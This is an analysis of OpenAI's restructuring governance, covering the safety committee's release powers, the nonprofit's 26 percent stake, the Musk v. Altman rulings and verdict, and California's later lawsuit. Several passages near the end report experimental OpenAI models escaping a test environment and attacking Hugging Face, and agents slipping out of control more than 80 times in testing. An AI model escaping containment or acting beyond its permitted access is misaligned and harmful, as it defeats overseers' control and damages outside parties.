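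Under the October terms, the committee makes the decision and should not consider the model's earnings. Its members owe their duty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. They should not even consider that profits could fund the nonprofit's good works, because the nonprofit is itself a stockholder and the rule excludes stockholders' financial interests.

If the committee halts the release, investors will have trouble suing over the lost revenue because the company's charter forbids its directors to consider that revenue when deciding a question of safety. An investor might argue that directors "shall" balance competing interests under the PBC statute and that a charter cannot remove that duty. The MOU relies on another section of Delaware's corporation law, 141(a), which lets a charter depart from the default rules on how a board manages a company. Even if the investor were right, the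 balancing duty is so lenient that a decision to hold back a dangerous model would almost certainly satisfy it.

If the PBC's managers release the model anyway, they breach the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The nonprofit can sue to enforce the contract, and it can also remove the PBC's directors. If it does neither, Bonta can take the nonprofit to San Francisco Superior Court, the venue for disputes under the MOU. He would have to proceed against the nonprofit because it is the only other party to the MOU.

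The harder case is a committee that has doubts but allows the release because the company needs the money. Either attorney general could then sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty. A fellow director could probably sue too, at least in California, but the model's users and the wider public could not. Bonta's office is also unlikely to let Musk sue on the public's behalf, since OpenAI noted in its May letter that the office had recently refused his application to do so.

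An attorney general would still have to prove why the committee acted, and courts are lenient with directors who can give a respectable reason. The mission supplies one, because OpenAI's charter of principles, which the PBC must publish and follow, says OpenAI has to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. A director could therefore defend a risky release as a way of staying ahead of less careful rivals, without mentioning revenue. The rule excludes financial motives much better than competitive ones. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it made each important decision, which would help with this problem.

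The board resolution of September 15, 2024 that defines the committee's powers was still not public when the recapitalization closed. The analysis also depends on someone treating the question as one of safety. If the question were whether to lobby against a safety law, for example, the PBC's board would probably decide by balancing competing interests. The nonprofit could respond only by removing directors, most of whom would also be its own directors. In Lipton's terms, the nonprofit is a controller when it chooses the board or stops a dangerous model, but it no longer runs the business.

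### What the nonprofit received

According to OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the PBC after the recapitalization. That stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. All of them own ordinary stock with no cap on its returns.

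The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It takes effect if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the more the increase exceeds tenfold, the more shares the nonprofit gets. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but had not disclosed the formula when the deal closed.

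OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The new terms drop both restrictions. Tyler Whitmer called the change a "poignant loss" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, although he thought the attorneys general had won major concessions. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive claim to OpenAI's cloud business, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported.

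The charge that the nonprofit was underpaid rests on its old right to all profits above the caps. Not for Private Gain called the deal a loss for the public unless the shares and the warrant were together worth as much as the expected value of that right plus the nonprofit's ordinary stake. Two undisclosed figures would settle much of the argument: the total that investors and staff could have taken out before reaching their caps, and the nonprofit's share of profits below the caps. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit's share was about 2 percent. Chan Loui read the tax filing to mean that it was at most half.

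The table sets the total of all the caps at $100. For each assumption, it compares what the nonprofit would have received with 26 percent of everything. It leaves out the warrant, later dilution and the timing of payments.

| OpenAI's total payouts | Old deal, 2% share below the caps | Old deal, 50% share below the caps | New deal, 26% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 | $25 | $13 |
| $100 | $2 | $50 | $26 |
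| $200 | $102 | $150 | $52 |
| $1,000 | $902 | $950 | $260 |

If the nonprofit's old share was near half, the new deal underpaid it at every level of success, at least before counting the warrant. If the share was 2 percent, the nonprofit gains from the new deal until total payouts exceed the caps by about a third. Beyond that point it loses, enormously if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined when they created the caps. The charge that the nonprofit was underpaid therefore depends on either a large old share or a good chance of extreme profits.

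OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the second assumption. Under the old structure, every new investor would have added another capped claim ahead of the nonprofit's. A cap of even ten times on the $40 billion round of April 2025 would have put $400 billion ahead of the nonprofit. If the caps were due to rise by 20 percent a year, they would have grown about fifteenfold in 15 years, faster than the share price has to grow for the warrant to pay. The nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its money. It now has stock that gains value from the first dollar of the company's growth, and the company can raise capital more easily.

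OpenAI can also point to its independent financial advisers, its board's unanimous approval and the two official reviews, though the reviews are weaker evidence on price than they appear. Jennings had Moelis's advice and listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims. But Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion without the caps and the warrant's formula.

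The size of the final stake also doesn't prove that the reviews raised the price. Not for Private Gain compared it with a $30 billion stake that the press reported in January 2025, which was 9 to 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation. But the $37.5 billion stake reported in the fall of 2024 was already about 24 percent of OpenAI's value at the time. Compared with that earlier stake, the nonprofit's percentage hardly changed, and nearly all the increase to $130 billion came from the company's higher valuation.

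OpenAI's position that it owed no premium for control, because no control changed hands, is only partly right. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors and stop releases, but gave up management of the business and the mission's priority in commercial decisions. On Chan Loui and Horwitz's view, the nonprofit was owed something for what it gave up. The published terms do not show whether the 26 percent includes any such payment.

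Some opponents did not think a better price would have fixed the deal. Before it closed, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject a planned $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI as a whole had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting in court, saying in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The MOU expressly left the parties' rights in other litigation unchanged.

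## How the agreements have been tested since November 2025

Lipton has made no known public comment since November 2025 on OpenAI's finished structure, the Musk trial, the planned share listing or California's lawsuit. Since then, she and Levin have released podcast episodes on Tesla and on Musk and securities fraud, but no episode title up to May 2026 mentions OpenAI. Musk's federal case reached a verdict, which tested her 2024 view that business law would not permit his kind of suit.

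### How Musk got to trial

By 2026 Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, and he accused it of breaking both. OpenAI asked the court to reject the claim without a trial, arguing in part that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust.

In a January 15, 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as the trust's settlor, the person who creates a trust by giving property to it. The third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, gives settlors that right. The second edition, from 1959, did not, but she found that California courts follow the third. She also found that Musk had a "special interest" in the trust, because he had kept a right to advise on the use of his money and had some evidence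 that he had attached conditions to it. She held that California's charity statute also gave him standing, even though the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters, assets and alleged breaches were in California.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given his money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to recommend charities. The judge answered that the funds had passed the money on as Musk advised, and that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. The court put Musk's gifts at about $38 million, less than the $44.6 million he had alleged in 2024.

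Lipton's "wouldn't permit" was therefore too strong as a prediction about the courts, though perhaps not as a statement about business law. The judge let Musk sue under the law of trusts, which Lipton had not mentioned, and on a theory that was not central to the suit she was discussing. The judge also treated the dispute as about more than how Altman managed the company, and thought there was a genuine question whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts. Still, this was one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and state courts are free to reject it.

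The evidence in her order also bears on the older questions of control and price. In February 2022, almost three years before OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control, Altman shared restructuring ideas with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". In tax law, private benefit means a charity serving private parties, so OpenAI apparently saw nonprofit control as a legal risk as well as an obstacle to raising money.

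OpenAI's representative testified that the 2019 partnership's profit cap, above which the nonprofit received the excess, was "north of $250 billion". This sets a minimum for one of the two figures missing from the debate over whether the nonprofit was underpaid. If the cap was $250 billion and the nonprofit's share of profits below it was only 2 percent, its new 26 percent stake gives it more than the old deal until total payouts reach about $330 billion. Later investments probably raised that threshold considerably, since Microsoft could redeem up to $60 billion on its 2023 investment alone, and that limit was due to rise every year.

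### The verdict of May 18, 2026

Four claims against OpenAI and one against Microsoft survived the January order. The jury did not decide the two fraud claims. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI side. Microsoft faced a claim that it had aided and abetted the breach. Musk wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages paid into a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

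The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had filed on August 5, 2024, and the question was whether he had known, or should have known, the basis for his claims before the cut-off dates. The American Bazaar gives those dates as August 5, 2021 for the first count, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third.

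Considerable evidence suggested that he had. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said that the change was gradual and that he understood its full extent only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Nothing in the record showed that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. In January the judge thought that dispute needed a trial. After the verdict she said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

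The verdict settles very little about OpenAI. Jurors answered only the timing questions on their form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, stress that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. The verdict also does not support Lipton's 2024 view, since Musk lost because he sued too late, not because the law denied him a claim. Another donor who objected to the October 2025 recapitalization could cite the ruling on standing and, if a three-year limit ran from that date, would have until October 2028 to sue. OpenAI would surely reply that any harm began in 2019.

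Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but there is no confirmation that an appeal is pending. His prospects look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and what Musk knew and when is a question of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, though that overstates the obstacle to filing an appeal.

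### Has OpenAI kept the attorneys general's terms?

Some of the best evidence that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay releases came from Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or why.

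Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, but the attorneys general had just given the nonprofit the final say on safety.

Not For Private Gain (2026) drew on both men's testimony in a September update reviewing 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. The group counted five as met and eight as presumably met, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially breached: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security, the promise to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent.

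The group's doubts about the first of these grew out of a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The rule governs what directors may consider, and an incident like that is better evidence of poor security than of improper motives, so "potentially" seems the right word. It is unclear what the committee knew beforehand. The committee has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. That ought to cover how the company tests its models as well as when it releases them, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

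OpenAI's safety rules do not clear this up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI last revised that document in April 2025, before the recapitalization, so it does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, which penalizes breaches. Not For Private Gain noted that this second framework mainly covers models in outside use, so it largely leaves out unreleased models, the kind involved in the July incident. In August OpenAI promised new safeguards and a revised Preparedness Framework, and said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

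The complaint about resources is easier to assess. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. By September, it had no chief executive and had not announced anyone whose job was to help the committee supervise the PBC. The committee's members are part-time directors.

Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company passes a narrow test of independence. A stricter test would include business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the arrangement published about a year after the MOU, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held equity in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, another OpenAI business partner. These ties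 make the board's power to decide who counts as independent more important than it looked in October 2025, though they don't prove that any director put private interests first.

OpenAI did meet one deadline after the September update appeared, about six weeks early. It had to have a second nonprofit director who does not sit on the PBC's board, and on September 9 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. According to the report card, OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is fair given the number of shared directors, although a specialist in AI safety may influence the nonprofit board's decisions more than one vote in 11 suggests.

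The critics disagree about whether OpenAI kept its mission unchanged. The report card accuses OpenAI of having quietly dropped safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain counted the requirement of an unchanged mission as met. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission, due around the end of October 2026, was meant to make this easier.

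### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition statute and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. In the introduction, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. He does not invoke the MOU or charity law there.

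Bonta thus opened the case as a protector of consumers and the public, a role he would have had even if OpenAI had never been a charity. There are practical reasons for that choice. A charity case would require him to show that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, which could depend on what a few people knew and why they acted. In an unfair competition case, he can rely on what the company did and told the public. He can also sue the PBC, which is not a party to the MOU.

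Bonta does not necessarily think OpenAI has complied with the MOU. He blames the incident on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", and he would have to prove something similar to show that the PBC had broken its mission-only rule. California's unfair competition law also lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws, so charity law could still enter the case.

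The suit suggests that the MOU's monitoring terms were weaker than they looked. The terms guarantee Bonta's office regular meetings, but he alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, though it did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The remedy is also awkward, because any civil penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

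### Directors whom investors cannot easily remove

Almost all these complaints are that the nonprofit does too little. Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter argued in a May 2026 paper that directors whom investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little. They thanked Lipton for comments on the paper, but that does not mean she agrees with it.

OpenAI's directors nearly fit that description, since investors would find it very hard to remove them. The directors might do too much by holding back a useful model over a remote risk. Investors would have little recourse, and the public could also lose if the model would have done more good than harm. Kolter's two formal delays may have been wise or excessive, but outsiders cannot tell which without the committee's reasons.

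The opposite worry is that directors will yield to investors even though those investors cannot dismiss them. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compared the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the companies' conduct. Lévesque announced the report in *Coming Soon* (2026), concluding that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that upcoming share listings make the pressure worse. Aprill made a similar point about the directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

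The second worry has more evidence at OpenAI. The board that fired Altman in 2023 did not answer to investors, yet it gave way within days. A company that constantly needs new capital has to keep investors willing to supply it, regardless of their voting power. But both worries can be valid, because directors who are protected from removal are free to follow their own judgment, which can be too timid or too zealous.

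A stock market listing could change the balance. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a proposed offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Catherine Bracy (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit's Class N stock would let it keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. Without shares, the nonprofit would have less reason to favor profit, but it would also lose no money if OpenAI were too cautious. It also could no longer vote those shares against removing a director.

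Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has already partly separated control from ownership. A trust designed to have five financially disinterested trustees can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The Class N powers are better protected because the nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce them. The MOU does not list changes to the committee's contract among those that require such notice.
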